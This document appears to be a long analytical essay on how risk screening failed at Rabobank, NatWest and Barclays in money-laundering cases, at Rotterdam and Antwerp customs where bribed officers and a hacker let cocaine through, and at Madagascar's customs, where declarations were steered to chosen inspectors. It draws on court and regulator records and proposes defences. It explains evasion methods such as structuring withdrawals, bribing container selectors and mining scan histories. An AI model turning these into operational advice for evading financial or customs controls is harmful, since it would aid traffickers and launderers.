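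Under another policy, the bank treated a customer's explanation for structured withdrawals as grounds not to file a suspicious activity report, even though the customer had in effect admitted to dodging a reporting rule. The customer explained the withdrawals, which totaled hundreds of thousands of dollars, as a way to take cash across the US border without making the report required for amounts over $10,000.

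A business in Tecate withdrew more than $1 million a year, often in amounts of $9,500 and several times in one day. The bank correctly recognised this as structuring and filed reports on it between 2004 and 2009. It filed none from 2010 until August 2012, even though the withdrawals continued and staff knew the cash went to Mexico. By the time the bank closed the account in July 2013, the structured withdrawals since 2009 had reached at least $7.3 million.

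### Mexico's cash limits and the cover-up

On 15 June 2010 the Mexican government announced limits on the dollar cash that Mexican banks could accept, to make laundering harder for drug traffickers. Martin told colleagues that the limits would probably bring more cash to Rabobank's border branches. The U.S. Attorney's Office gives no figures for the cash or accounts that followed, so the evidence for an influx is Martin's forecast and the branches' continued dependence on Mexican deposits. The bank kept soliciting cash-heavy customers from Mexico until May 2013, when it stopped opening accounts for companies based there. An executive had acknowledged to the Calexico managers that the bank could not confirm where the cash came from and lacked the resources to do the necessary checks.

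In February 2010 an email warned that one Calexico customer was having branch staff count its cash, then wiring the money to Mexican currency exchanges the next day. Martin and his supervisor left the account open because the branch wanted more business from the customer. In August 2011 a court ordered the accounts seized, on suspicion that the owners took part in drug smuggling and money laundering. Rabobank closed the accounts that December and filed its first suspicious activity report about ten months later.

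A new executive took over the anti-money-laundering program in July 2012 and almost immediately noticed that the bank had stopped filing reports on continuing activity. She warned senior management that autumn and repeated her concerns to the OCC. A consultant then found much the same problems and presented them to senior managers and the board in early 2013. At the time, the bank was planning a merger that an OCC order could have endangered.

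When the OCC asked for the consultant's assessment in March 2013, an executive replied that the consultant had never completed one. The bank handed over the reports about four weeks later, after repeated requests, with a letter containing more false statements. It dismissed the executive who had raised the alarm and demoted a manager who had taken her concerns to the OCC.

Rabobank pleaded guilty in February 2018 to conspiring to obstruct the OCC's examination and agreed to forfeit $368.7 million. It also admitted creating policies that prevented adequate investigations. The failure was therefore partly deliberate, and some of the people running the system did not want it to find more. In an agreement that deferred his prosecution, Martin admitted his part in the bank's failure to maintain a proper anti-money-laundering program.

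An honest bank could keep such a list and make each clearance expire when the customer's activity changes. It could also fully review a random sample of the alerts on listed customers to estimate how many clearances were out of date.

### A gold dealer that would bring no cash

In NatWest's case, by contrast, the sentencing judge found no deliberate flouting of the rules and no criminal intent, neither of which the offences require (Cockerill, 2021, *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) -v- National Westminster Bank Plc*). She relied on facts agreed between the bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator that prosecuted it.

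Fowler Oldfield, a gold dealer in Bradford, applied for a NatWest account in 2011. The bank first refused because of the risk, then agreed after the relationship manager, the employee responsible for the customer, sent more supporting information. He said that the company would buy gold with cash from a currency exchange and sell it the same day for electronic payment, that sales would be about £15 million a year, and that NatWest would handle no cash.

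The bank rated the company high-risk and approved it on condition that the manager watch the account closely and carry out an extra review after six months. No document shows whether he did the review.

Fowler Oldfield soon began withdrawing cash directly from NatWest. Between January 2012 and early November 2013 it received more than £36 million electronically and withdrew more than £25 million in cash. The withdrawals already departed from the plan, but they fitted a business that bought gold for cash. In November 2013 the flow reversed, and the company began depositing cash and sending electronic payments to its gold suppliers.

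| Month | Cash deposited | NatWest's risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | £148,760 | High |
| December 2013 | £395,500 | High, then low from 7 December |
| January 2014 | £700,868 | Low |
| February 2014 | £1,219,264 | Low |
| March 2014 | £936,969 | Low |
| April 2014 | £1,872,644 | Low, then medium from 17 April |
| May 2014 | £2,168,068 | Medium |
| June 2014 | £2,353,156 | Medium |

The company deposited up to £1.8 million in a day. Over about five years it paid in roughly £365 million, about £264 million of it in cash. About £66.5 million of the total arrived after 23 June 2016, by which time NatWest knew of the police investigation and was helping with it without telling the customer.

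### How the rating fell and how much it mattered

The rating fell without anyone making a decision about this customer, because of two projects meant to improve the bank's data. One, intended to describe customers' industries more precisely, wrongly changed Fowler Oldfield's from "precious metals" to "wholesale of metals and metal ores". The other recalculated risk ratings across the corporate bank, mostly from information already in its systems. The wrong industry and the company's British location may together have produced the low rating, although NatWest could not say definitively how it happened. The relationship manager raised the rating to medium in April 2014, and it returned to high only in March 2016.

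Cockerill calls the downgrade one of the key failings. But judging by the table, little of the money arrived under the low rating. Of the about £201 million in cash that came in between November 2013 and June 2016, at most £5.1 million arrived in months when NatWest rated the company low-risk for all or part of the month. Most of the rest came in under the medium rating, which was also wrong.

A correct rating might not have helped much either. NatWest was supposed to review high-risk customers every year, but it missed the review due in November 2012, when the rating was still high. The monitoring software had no special rules for high-risk customers until the spring of 2016. The investigators who handled alerts could not see the rating and did not ask for it.

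The software also wrongly treated cash deposited through the bank's cash centres, which count and store notes in bulk, as cheques. NatWest's rules for cheques were less strict than its rules for cash, and for most of the relationship no cheque rules were running. The bank had sometimes switched them off because they produced too many alerts.

The deposits did go through a broader check that compared activity with past patterns. It was called the Security Blanket, the same name as U.S. Bank's scoring tool. But the check gave extra weight to cash, so the mislabelled deposits scored lower than they should have. Nobody had adjusted the check since 2008. From September 2015 a new rule did flag some of Fowler Oldfield's cash, but confusingly as large cheque deposits.

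### How investigators closed the warnings

Staff who handled the cash noticed warning signs that the software could not detect. At a cash centre in Washington, in north-east England, they noticed unusual numbers of Scottish banknotes and a musty smell that suggested long storage. They raised concerns repeatedly in the summer of 2014 and set up a team to monitor the deposits. The experienced manager of the Basingstoke cash centre described the activity as the most suspicious he had seen. He reported it to a financial crime manager, who thought the file already explained it well enough.

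Other branches raised no concerns, including some that took in between £12 million and £43 million. In some cases the cash arrived in black bin bags that tore under its weight, or there was too much of it to fit in the safes.

Between November 2013 and June 2016, employees filed 11 internal reports about Fowler Oldfield and the software raised 10 alerts. Investigators closed them without reporting the company to the authorities. Most of the work went to a new office in Borehamwood, whose staff had little experience, often left, and felt pressure to close alerts within 30 days. They did not have or ask for the file describing the customer's business, so they could not compare the company's activity with the expectation that it would bring no cash. The records of 19 investigations carried out before March 2016 contain no assessment of whether the change of business was credible.

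Investigators relied on the relationship manager's assurance as a standing clearance, rather than on the official rating. When an internal report in 2015 led the bank to ask him whether the customer needed a fresh review, he answered that the activity was "fully explained", and the bank accepted this without checking. He himself had noted in June 2014 that the change of business had significant money-laundering implications, but the note led to no review, and investigators could not access the system that held it.

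Each closed warning also made the next one easier to close. Investigators reviewed alerts one at a time and did not consider what their growing number meant. Researchers have run experiments on how far reviewers defer to earlier verdicts, but at NatWest the software also changed. According to Cockerill, it learned from experience, so clearing an alert made future alerts on the account less likely.

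In July 2014 the National Crime Agency, prompted by the Scottish banknotes, asked NatWest for information about Fowler Oldfield. The bank did not record the request on the customer's file and did not review the customer in response. A year later an investigator looking at a different customer, a supplier of wigs and hair extensions, filed a suspicious activity report that mentioned Fowler Oldfield. The supplier had received about £387,000 from the gold dealer and passed it on through a pub business to money-transfer firms. That trail was odd enough to prompt a report by itself, but the gold dealer's relationship manager was also not the one explaining the activity to the investigator.

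According to AML Intelligence, a trade news service, the police began investigating in 2016 because a security firm had reported that cash pick-ups from the dealer were rising steeply. NatWest then filed 13 suspicious activity reports on conduct going back to 2013.

In December 2021 Cockerill fined the bank £264.8 million. NatWest was the first bank to be criminally convicted under Britain's money-laundering regulations. It had taken about £400,000 in fees from Fowler Oldfield but lost money on the customer overall because of an unpaid loan. Its parent group had authorised £700 million of anti-money-laundering spending between 2010 and 2015, whereas TD had held its budget flat.

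To fix how it cleared customers, the bank introduced a monthly report so that any customer whose high-risk rating was lowered would get a fresh review. Staff had to escalate an account after repeatedly deciding not to report it, and their training stressed challenging relationship managers and judging each case independently of earlier decisions.

### Barclays and the dealer's business partner

Some of Fowler Oldfield's money went from NatWest to a Barclays account held by Stunt & Co, a gold company owned by James Stunt, whom a court later acquitted of money laundering. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) to Barclays, the company opened the account in January 2015 and described its business as gold refining and trading. Barclays recorded it under a code for shops selling jewellery, watches and clocks, and rated it low-risk without noting why. The wrong code cannot fully explain the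 rating, because the bank's policy treated jewellers as higher-risk too.

Barclays had several early chances to reconsider the account. The company said in its application that it would not trade outside the European Union, but 11 days after the account opened, its representatives described a plan to buy gold in West Africa and sell it in the Middle East. That spring, the bank's wealth-management team considered accepting Stunt as a client but could not establish where his money came from. The team did not pass its concerns to the people responsible for the company's account.

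Between July 2015 and August 2016, Fowler Oldfield sent Stunt & Co £46.8 million in 561 payments. Stunt & Co had told Barclays to expect a turnover of £3 million a year, and a business plan a few weeks later forecast about £11 million. The FCA says none of the payments triggered a monitoring alert, not even a £1 million transfer on 31 December 2015 that was ten times larger than any earlier one from Fowler Oldfield.

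Press reports about Stunt's wealth led Barclays to carry out an extra review of the company in January 2016. The bank's relationship director calculated that Fowler Oldfield was sending between £300,000 and £900,000 a day. He considered the risk of criminal money to be medium but thought that checks on the dealer, including inspections by the tax authority, reduced it. He had asked for evidence of the inspections but never received it. The documents he did receive included a tax form that listed the gold dealer's trade as mainly food, drink or tobacco. Nobody asked why, and the rating stayed low.

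In August 2016, law enforcement told Barclays that it suspected Fowler Oldfield of laundering money and that Stunt & Co was one of three main recipients of its payments. The intelligence team that received the request started tracing the payments but lacked the staff to finish. It did not record the request on any system that other reviewers could see.

A month later, after court orders and police raids on both companies, a different team began investigating Stunt & Co without knowing about the request. Its report mentioned the raids but left out that they concerned money laundering and had led to 12 arrests. In March 2017, the team concluded that it did not need to take further action.

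Because of the low rating, Barclays carried out no periodic review of Stunt & Co in 2018 or 2019. This is the clearest example in the case of a rating preventing scrutiny. But the lack of reviews did little direct damage, because the payments from Fowler Oldfield had stopped in 2016 and a court order froze the accounts from August 2018. The low rating mattered more in 2015, when a high one would have required stronger checks before the money arrived.

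Barclays did not examine its wider exposure to the dealer until March 2021, when the FCA announced that it would prosecute NatWest. The FCA fined Barclays £39.3 million for failing to manage the risk with due skill and care.

### How the criminal trials ended

On 4 March 2025, a court in Leeds convicted four men of money laundering. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Four people convicted of one of the largest money laundering prosecutions* (2025) names them as Fowler Oldfield's directors, Gregory Frankel and Daniel Rawson, and two men with their own companies, Haroon Rashid and Arjun Babber. Couriers had brought in the cash in sports bags, carrier bags and holdalls, and 12 of the couriers had already been convicted. Staff counted the money by machine, and then the Post Office or the security company G4S took it to NatWest.

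The same court found Stunt not guilty. According to the FCA, he was acquitted because he neither knew nor suspected that the money was criminal. The FCA still regards the £46.8 million as the proceeds of crime and believes that launderers used his company's account for part of their scheme. This is consistent with his acquittal, since criminals can send money through an account whose owner doesn't know where it came from.

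The four convicted men received sentences of between 10 years and 11 years 8 months. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Four people jailed for one of the largest money laundering cases* (2025) puts the operation at £266 million. Dickinson's *Four sentenced over £200m money laundering plot connected to Bradford gold dealer* (2025) reports that only one of the four was in court for the sentencing. A later trial ended in July 2026 with the conviction of two more men, whom AML Intelligence names as Haider and Rivers. In October, Leeds Crown Court jailed Samir Jagirdar, a director of the London company Pure Nines, for seven years, according to Pratahkal's *मनी लॉन्ड्रिंग मामला* (2026), a Hindi-language news report.

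### Did the launderers seek out the low rating?

Sze explained why he chose TD, but Cockerill cites no similar statement from anyone at Fowler Oldfield about NatWest. The argument that Fowler Oldfield deliberately targeted NatWest therefore has to rely on circumstantial evidence.

The timing is the best circumstantial evidence that the launderers learned of the low rating and took advantage of it. The police suspect that the laundering operation began in January 2014, a month after the downgrade. But large cash deposits had started in November, when the rating was still high, and they kept growing after the manager raised it to medium in April. The launderers would also have needed someone inside the bank to tell them, because the rating was kept in an internal database that even NatWest's investigators did not consult. Cockerill says the bank was in no way complicit in the laundering.

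At both NatWest and Barclays, the launderers more likely benefited from an error they could not see than caused it by misdescribing their business. NatWest's downgrade followed a bulk correction of data, and the bank had earlier described the company accurately as a dealer in precious metals. Barclays chose the wrong code after Stunt & Co had correctly named its trade.

The directors could still have learned from how the bank responded. Cash deposits rose from about £149,000 in the first month to £2.4 million in the eighth. Launderers who were testing the bank with small sums first would have produced a similar pattern, but so would launderers who were gradually taking on more criminal clients. Either way, the directors could see that NatWest kept accepting the money. They could also find out which explanations satisfied the relationship manager, who, according to the bank's barrister, saw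 the customer often and may well have come to trust it. The gold trade gave them a plausible reason to handle cash, and they could keep using that explanation without knowing about ratings or mislabelled cheques.

The same probably holds for Rabobank's customers. Nothing in the charge suggests that any of them knew about the Verified List, but anyone who made suspicious deposits there for three years would have noticed that the account stayed open.

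Keeping ratings secret is therefore a weak defence, because a customer can benefit from being marked as safe without knowing about it. NatWest already had the information it needed for a better defence. Fowler Oldfield had said that it would not deposit cash, so a rule comparing deposits with what customers had told the bank could have flagged the company in November 2013, whatever its rating, provided that the software identified cash deposits correctly.

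## Cocaine containers cleared before inspection at Rotterdam and Antwerp

Cocaine traffickers at Rotterdam paid to have their containers treated as safe, whereas the launderers at NatWest and Rabobank may never have known that their bank had marked them as safe. The traffickers bribed a customs officer who chose which containers to inspect and a port worker who arranged where containers stood. They also hired a hacker who could see which companies' containers customs rarely scanned. Courts convicted all three, and prosecutors accused another customs officer of recording a check that never happened.

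### How customs chooses a container

Software at Rotterdam sorts goods by risk. It draws on millions of customs declarations and other risk information, according to Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2017), a record of ministers' written answers to the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Selection officers in the pre-arrival department choose which containers their colleagues will examine.

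The government reported 42,900 scans and 7,225 physical checks of incoming containers with non-EU goods. The MPs who had asked put the port's traffic at 12 million containers a year, which would mean about 0.4% were checked. The true share was probably higher, because the 12 million was not limited to non-EU goods. *Inside Job*, an investigation by the journalism network OCCRP, cites an estimate that 2% of containers across Europe's main ports were inspected in 2021.

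Under EU law, customs can also recognise a firm as an Authorised Economic Operator if the firm shows that it knows its own flows of goods and has security measures. The firm may then face fewer checks, which frees officers for riskier cargo. The government told the MPs that customs took into account the risk of criminals abusing this status, and that firms that only carry other people's containers do not get fewer checks.

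A container's status can also change after selection. Officers enter the results of their checks in the customs system, terminal staff control where the container stands, and a driver needs a code to collect it. According to OCCRP, up to 10,000 people at a single shipping company may be able to see these codes.

### A selector who sold clearances

Gerrit G., a Rotterdam customs officer in the pre-arrival department, removed containers from the selection for inspection in return for 7.5% of the value of the drugs inside, according to DutchNews.nl's *Corrupt customs officer jailed for 14 years for pivotal role in Rotterdam*. In 2017 the Rotterdam district court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. It convicted him over two shipments, in November 2014 and April 2015, that together held 3,400 kg of cocaine, according to NL Times' *Former customs officer gets 14 years for drug trafficking at Rotterdam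 port*. Three other men received sentences of between three and ten years.

G. could overrule the software, so it may have worked correctly on both shipments. A container he released looked like any other that a selector had judged harmless, and customs had no inspection result to contradict him because his decision had prevented the inspection. Police arrested him after intercepting 400 kg of cocaine. They found €1.1 million in cash at his home and another €1 million in bank accounts. Prosecutors estimated that he had earned at least €3.5 million, which at his rate corresponds to about €47 million worth of drugs. The Daily Herald's *Prison for corrupt Customs officer* reports that the court suspected he had let other shipments through.

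In March 2016 prosecutors announced the arrest of another Rotterdam customs officer, whom they suspected of letting containers through without inspection for many years. NL Times' *Customs officer accused of drug trafficking, money laundering* (2016) cites customs sources who said the officer and G. had worked together in the pre-arrival department. The prosecutor would not confirm this.

An MP then asked for a complete list of the goods that bribed customs staff had let in over the previous five years. The government replied that neither customs nor the prosecutors could compile one, because they could not include goods they did not know about (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2016).

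By then customs had restricted remote working and arranged for two selectors to judge some of the containers with a drug risk. It had also added a random sample of such containers and planned to have the software assign work at random. Random assignment would matter a great deal if the claim about the two colleagues were true, because a second selector gives little protection when a trafficker can bribe both and knows which containers they will get.

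### A check recorded while the ship was at sea

Prosecutors accused another Rotterdam officer, Hassan O., of falsifying an inspection record. The case began in February 2019, when 1,516 kg of cocaine was found in a container of Brazilian mangoes. According to NL Times' *Arrested customs officer linked to second suspected drug transport*, prosecutors said O. had released the container after entering in the customs system that a sniffer dog had checked it. They said nobody had checked it and the ship had not yet reached Rotterdam.

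They also linked his login to a container of Ecuadorean bananas released in December 2018, again while it was still at sea. An unknown company collected it, and about 50 boxes disappeared. A sniffer dog later reacted to the container, but officers found no drugs.

O. denied involvement. His lawyer argued that customs employees could easily log into one another's accounts, and after 18 months investigators had found no unexplained money. NL Times' *Customs agent linked to 1,500 kg cocaine bust could get 12 years* reports that prosecutors pointed to messages on his encrypted phone and asked for a 12-year prison sentence. Both articles predate the verdict, due on 7 August 2020, so they establish only what the prosecutors alleged.

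If the prosecutors had the timing right, the customs system accepted a sniffer-dog check of a container that was still at sea. This error was much easier to catch than G.'s, because customs could have compared the time of every recorded check with the ship's arrival and found entries like this one, whoever made them. Shared accounts are a separate problem, because even a second officer's approval proves little if one person can log in as both.

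### Drugs moved into released containers

Customs can correctly clear a container and still let cocaine through, because traffickers can put drugs in it afterwards. An employee of a transhipment company at Rotterdam took bribes to have containers from suspicious countries placed close to containers from trusted ones. Other people then moved the drugs into containers that customs had already released. NL Times' *Port worker gets 6 years for cocaine trafficking* reports that the court convicted him over three shipments totalling 1,150 kg. Police had caught him at a computer while he was arranging the handling of a container that held 363 kg.

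He did not need to influence the software or anyone at customs. If customs had inspected the suspicious container after the transfer, they would have found it clean. The court called him "a small link in a larger whole", and terminals probably employ many people who could do what he did.

Better risk scores would not have stopped this. Terminals could keep high-risk containers away from released ones, and customs could cancel a container's release if it had stood next to a high-risk one or if a seal had changed. Weighing containers again at the exit might reveal several extra tonnes, but would be less reliable at detecting a few hundred kilos in a full load.

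### The hacker's "lines"

Davy de Valk, a hacker in Rotterdam, sold traffickers advice on which companies' containers to use. A Dutch court found in 2022 that he could monitor how containers were scanned at the port. According to OCCRP, he used the scanning histories of companies that regularly shipped there to pick out those that customs rarely checked. For €500,000 he would recommend a container and arrange for the client to collect it at Rotterdam with forged transport orders.

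De Valk described the service in an encrypted message that the court cited: "You get a company that doesn't go through scan." This is far stronger evidence of knowledge of the screening than anything in the bank cases. His clients could have guessed that customs trusts regular importers, but De Valk had the companies' actual history and could choose among them. The companies apparently knew nothing about it. De Valk claimed that he was researching a video game and had sold the criminals bad information, which the court found "completely implausible".

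One of his lines was a well-known Dutch importer of tropical plants, which nobody accused of wrongdoing. During a routine check in February 2020, police in Costa Rica noticed that the weight of one of its Europe-bound containers did not match the declared figure, and they found 3.8 tonnes of cocaine inside. The company's good record at Rotterdam did not help the traffickers there, because the check did not depend on it.

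The prosecutors' valuation of the cocaine among the mangoes works out at €45,000 to €60,000 per kilo. At that price, the Costa Rican load would have been worth at least €170 million, so de Valk's fee was about 0.3% of its value or less, compared with the 7.5% that G. charged. The difference may be partly because de Valk could only tell clients where inspections were unlikely, while G. could prevent one. But de Valk charged a fixed price, which would have been a much larger share of a small load's value.

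De Valk later gained access to the systems of a container terminal in Antwerp with the help of an office clerk, who told police that someone had offered her €10,000. The systems held information about containers, drivers and staff passes. The court noted no evidence that he took part in further smuggling attempts after this.

In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal sentenced him to seven years instead of the original ten, partly because the appeal had taken more than 21 months. The court convicted him over the Antwerp intrusion, an attempted extortion and 210 kg of cocaine hidden in a container of wine (The Record, *Dutch court sentences hacker who used port systems to smuggle cocaine*; Paganini, 2026, *Dutch court convicts hacker who exploited port networks for drug trafficking*). He has appealed again. The finding about Rotterdam's scans comes from the 2022 judgment.

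Customs could make such histories less useful by scanning some containers from every company at random, so that no importer's record would guarantee avoiding a scan. It could also limit who sees the scanning results and look for accounts used to search the histories of many unrelated companies.

### Does better detection make insiders more valuable?

A trafficker who expects to lose few containers has little reason to bribe anyone. As inspections improve, a corrupt official can charge more to keep a container from being inspected.

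Suppose customs seizes a shipment with probability *p* if the trafficker has no help, and *q* if an insider helps. The insider takes a share *s* of the value of every shipment that arrives. The bribe is worth paying, leaving aside the risk of prison, if

$$(1-q)(1-s) > 1-p, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad s < \frac{p-q}{1-q}$$

If the insider can guarantee safe passage, *q* is zero and the most he can charge is *p*. Raising the chance of seizure from 10% to 20% therefore doubles the highest bribe a trafficker would rationally pay.

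G.'s rate of 7.5% therefore made sense only if his clients expected to lose more than 7.5% of their shipments without him. That is several times the 2% of containers that Europe's ports inspect. The clients presumably thought that the ports' selection made a container of South American cocaine much more likely than average to be checked. They may have been wrong, or have been paying for peace of mind.

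The formula also shows that better detection hurts traffickers, even though it raises the most an insider can charge. If the chance of seizure rises to 20%, the trafficker either loses a fifth of the cargo to customs on average or pays an insider up to a fifth of its value. Customs also has to limit what one insider can deliver. If random checks still catch 10% of the containers that a corrupt selector releases, the most he can charge falls from 20% to about 11%.

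There is little evidence on whether this happens. *Drug-related corruption at Schiphol Airport and the Port of Rotterdam* (Zürcher, Pardal and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research institute RAND Europe for the Dutch government, cites earlier research that strong security at these ports makes systematic infiltration more likely. It adds that automation gives criminals more reason to break into the information systems. But the study doesn't track bribes or attempts over time, so it can't show whether they increased as detection improved.

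In their own study, experts rated the damage that different kinds of corruption could do, on a scale from 1 to 4. At Rotterdam, bribery of customs officers, police and other enforcement staff scored highest at 3.3, compared with 2.8 for bribery in shipping companies. The experts also rated how well existing measures countered each threat. Measures against enforcement bribery scored 69.8 out of 100, one of the highest marks, while those against blackmail of lorry drivers and others who carry released goods inland scored only 52.1.

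These numbers are opinions about possible harm and don't measure how often bribery occurs. Only 8 to 20 experts took part, many scores were close together, and the wording of a threat affected its score. The experts worked on preventing corruption at the ports, so some may have been rating measures they had helped to create. Still, the low score for inland transport suggests that traffickers might turn to it if customs officers became harder to bribe.

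Traffickers still seek help from insiders. TaxLive reports that a Rotterdam court sentenced a customs employee to 43 months for selling information from the customs computer system, which helped drug shipments. In May 2026 the Dutch military police arrested a 24-year-old cargo worker at Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport, on suspicion of leaking logistics data to traffickers, according to NL Times (2026). These cases fit the argument, but they would also fit if corruption had held steady and police had become better at finding it. Bribery at Dutch customs is also not new, since courts convicted two customs employees between 2012 and 2016 of helping to import 11 kg of cocaine in return for bribes.

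Traffickers can also respond to better detection by moving to other ports. Zürcher and colleagues describe signs that tighter controls at Rotterdam were having this effect. A trafficker will not pay an insider 20% if another port offers the same chance of getting the cocaine through for less.

### Reforms and falling seizures

Recent reforms have extended controls to other places where traffickers have moved. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het bericht ‘Douane onderschepte in 2025 veel minder cocaïne’*, the Dutch justice minister, Van Weel (2026), told parliament in March that customs would install a fixed scanner at the port of Amsterdam and check more private flights. A Dutch customs attaché was also due to start work at the US National Targeting Center in February to improve information exchange. In Belgium, the seaports, inland ports and National Drug Commission launched a platform to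 share knowledge and run joint security projects, according to Port Technology International's *Dutch court jails hacker over port cocaine smuggling*.

Over the same period, Dutch customs seized much less cocaine. The figure for 2020 comes from DutchNews.nl's *Customs officers netted 48 tonnes of cocaine arriving in NL last year* (2021) and the others from Van Weel.

| Year | Cocaine seized by Dutch customs (kg) |
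|---|---|
| 2020 | About 48,000 |
| 2023 | 59,141 |
| 2024 | 37,642 |
| 2025 | 24,457 |

Van Weel credits the barriers that customs, police and their partners have put up at the big ports, and thinks some networks have probably moved elsewhere. Rising seizures at several other European ports are some evidence of this. At Amsterdam, customs found 4,712 kg of cocaine in two loads of timber from West Africa, and Spain and Portugal seized 11 submarines in 2025. At Antwerp, however, seizures rose slightly that year, but stayed far below their 2023 level.

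Customs knows how much cocaine it seizes, but not how much arrives or what share it catches. If it caught 25% in 2023, about 237 tonnes arrived that year. The 2025 figure could then mean that arrivals fell to 98 tonnes, or that 237 tonnes arrived again and customs caught only 10%. An internal Europol report cited by OCCRP put seizures at Rotterdam and Antwerp in 2022 at less than a third of the cocaine entering the ports, which is consistent with either explanation.

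MPs asked Van Weel whether as much cocaine might still be coming in while customs caught less of it. He answered that customs had not shifted its priorities towards cannabis and had carried out more checks at Rotterdam in 2025 than in 2024. His answer makes it less likely that seizures fell for lack of effort, but it does not rule out better concealment or corrupt staff. Van Weel mentions traffickers who soak clothing in dissolved cocaine or bind the drug chemically to another material. A corrupt selector like G. also reduces seizures, however many other containers his colleagues open.

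Single large finds also distort the totals. In early 2026 customs seized 4,830 kg at once at Rotterdam, a fifth of what it had found in all of 2025. The average find has become smaller, which may mean traffickers are spreading their risk over more containers.

Random checks would give a better estimate, but they find little when crime is rare, as in the example of the invented bank, and the government reported only 7,225 physical checks of any kind in its 2017 answer. Sampling only from the containers that software flags and selectors then release would take much less work and would also test the selectors. It could have caught G.'s shipments, but it would miss cocaine in the trusted importers' containers that the software never flags, which were the ones de Valk recommended.

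## Import declarations steered to chosen inspectors in Madagascar

Dutch customs planned to make bribery harder by having software assign work to its selectors at random. Customs at Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, already had a similar rule for assigning import declarations to inspectors. Some brokers apparently bypassed it with help from the customs IT department, and their declarations went to inspectors who treated them leniently.

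In *Corruption in Customs* (2021, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2023), Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues found the scheme by counting how often each broker's declarations went to each inspector. They did not observe any bribes, so their case for corruption is mostly statistical. Madagascar's customs managers found it convincing enough to punish several inspectors and suspend the head of IT.

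### How a declaration reaches an inspector

Importers hire licensed customs brokers to file their declarations and deal with customs. A contractor called GasyNet gives each declaration a risk score from 1 to 9 and recommends either a document check or a physical inspection. For a few high-risk declarations, it also estimates what the goods are worth, because the most common fraud is declaring too low a value.

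Customs software then sends the declaration to the inspector on duty with the fewest declarations waiting. Fast inspectors therefore get more declarations than slow ones, but a broker should not be able to choose which inspector gets a declaration. The inspector can overrule GasyNet's recommendation, correct the declared value, record fraud and set the tax.

The port had about 16 inspectors at a time. Each earned roughly $11,000 a year and oversaw about $17 million in taxes, or 1.3% of all the tax Madagascar collected. They dealt with only about 46 regular brokers, many of whom had worked in customs or hired people who had. In a national survey of inspectors, only 6% said customs punished unethical conduct.

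### The test for steering

The most direct test would check whether each declaration went to the least busy inspector, but the software kept no record of who was logged in. The researchers instead compared an inspector's share of one broker's declarations with the same inspector's share of all declarations at the port in that half-year:

$$\text{excess share} = \frac{\text{broker's declarations that the inspector handled}}{\text{all the broker's declarations}} - \frac{\text{all declarations that the inspector handled}}{\text{all declarations at the port}}$$

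In an invented example, an inspector handles 6% of the port's declarations and a broker files 200. Random assignment would give the inspector about 12 of them. A count of 17 would be weak evidence of steering, because chance alone would produce 17 or more roughly one time in ten. If the inspector gets 34, the excess share is 17% − 6% = 11 percentage points, and chance would produce a count that high less than once in ten million times. The test then marks all 34 declarations as suspect, although about 12 would have reached that inspector anyway.

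The researchers applied the test to 45,058 taxed declarations from January 2015 to November 2017. In an average half-year, 23 of the 690 possible pairs of inspector and broker met significantly more often than the rule allowed, and these pairs handled 10.3% of the declarations. At a 1% significance level, chance alone could produce about seven such pairs, and probably fewer, because the researchers also allowed for uncertainty about each inspector's normal share. They found almost no suspect pairs among imports that were exempt from tax or that inspectors did not check, where a broker would gain little from choosing the inspector.

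Most of the steering took place inside the software. The port manager could reassign declarations, for example when an inspector was ill, but 9.9% were with a suspect pair before the manager intervened. An outside auditor noticed that somebody was using the IT administrator's account several times a day, when a few times a year would be normal. The auditor also saw long queues outside the office of the head of IT, who had no obvious reason to receive visitors. When the researchers showed the port manager their early results, he acknowledged that manipulation was common.

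### Riskier goods, easier treatment

The steered declarations seem to have deserved more attention than the rest. GasyNet gave them an average risk score of 7.5, compared with 6.5 for other declarations, and their average tax rate was 36% rather than 30%. GasyNet had also issued its own estimate of the goods' value for 21% of them, compared with 8% of the others. The automated triage had therefore flagged many of the right cases, but they went to reviewers who were less likely to act on them.

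To measure how inspectors treated these declarations, the researchers estimated a regression of the form

$$Y_d = \beta \times \text{excess share}_{ib} + \text{controls} + \text{error}$$

where *Y* is an outcome for declaration *d*, such as the time it took to clear, and the excess share belongs to the inspector *i* and broker *b* involved. The controls include the risk score, tax rate, type of goods, country of origin and month. They also include a separate term for every inspector and every broker, so a careless inspector or an unusually honest broker should not distort the result.

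| Outcome | β (standard error) | Effect of an excess share 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance time (log) | −2.008 (0.361) | About a fifth less time, or four hours |
| Inspector records fraud | −0.275 (0.101) | 2.8 points less likely, when the average is about 8% |
| Correction to declared value (log) | −0.079 (0.022) | 0.8 points smaller, when the average is about 2% |
| Correction to tax (log) | −0.086 (0.031) | 0.9 points smaller, when the average is about 2% |
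| Estimated tax loss (log) | 0.389 (0.175) | 3.9% larger |

Without the controls, inspectors look stricter with the suspect declarations. They recorded fraud in 13% of these and 8% of the others, and took slightly longer to clear the suspect ones. The claim that they were lenient assumes they should have found even more fraud in such risky goods, so it depends on how well the controls capture the extra risk. The result for clearance time holds in every version of the analysis, but the estimate for fraud shrinks to between −0.12 and −0.16, and could be due to chance, if the regression leaves out the terms for individual brokers.

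Better information about risk would probably not have solved the problem. In a randomised trial in Madagascar, Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) found that more information helped reduce fraud, but corruption seemed to weaken the effect. According to the World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs*, inspectors who received detailed comments on high-risk declarations reported more fraud, but tax revenue hardly changed, especially on the declarations that should have raised the most.

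### What the scheme cost

The estimate of lost tax depends on what the goods were really worth. The researchers prefer to value them at the prices that exporting countries reported, using weights measured at the port. On that basis, the suspect declarations would have produced 26% more tax without the scheme, and the port's total would have been about 3% higher, the highest of their five estimates. The lowest, 0.9%, uses the prices that other importers in Madagascar declared, which may also have been too low.

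A few people accounted for most of the losses. In a typical half-year, the inspector with the largest losses was responsible for a third of the total, or about $677,000, and the top two for 55%. Three brokers accounted for about half. The inspectors' share of this money is unknown, since brokers, importers and IT staff probably took some of it.

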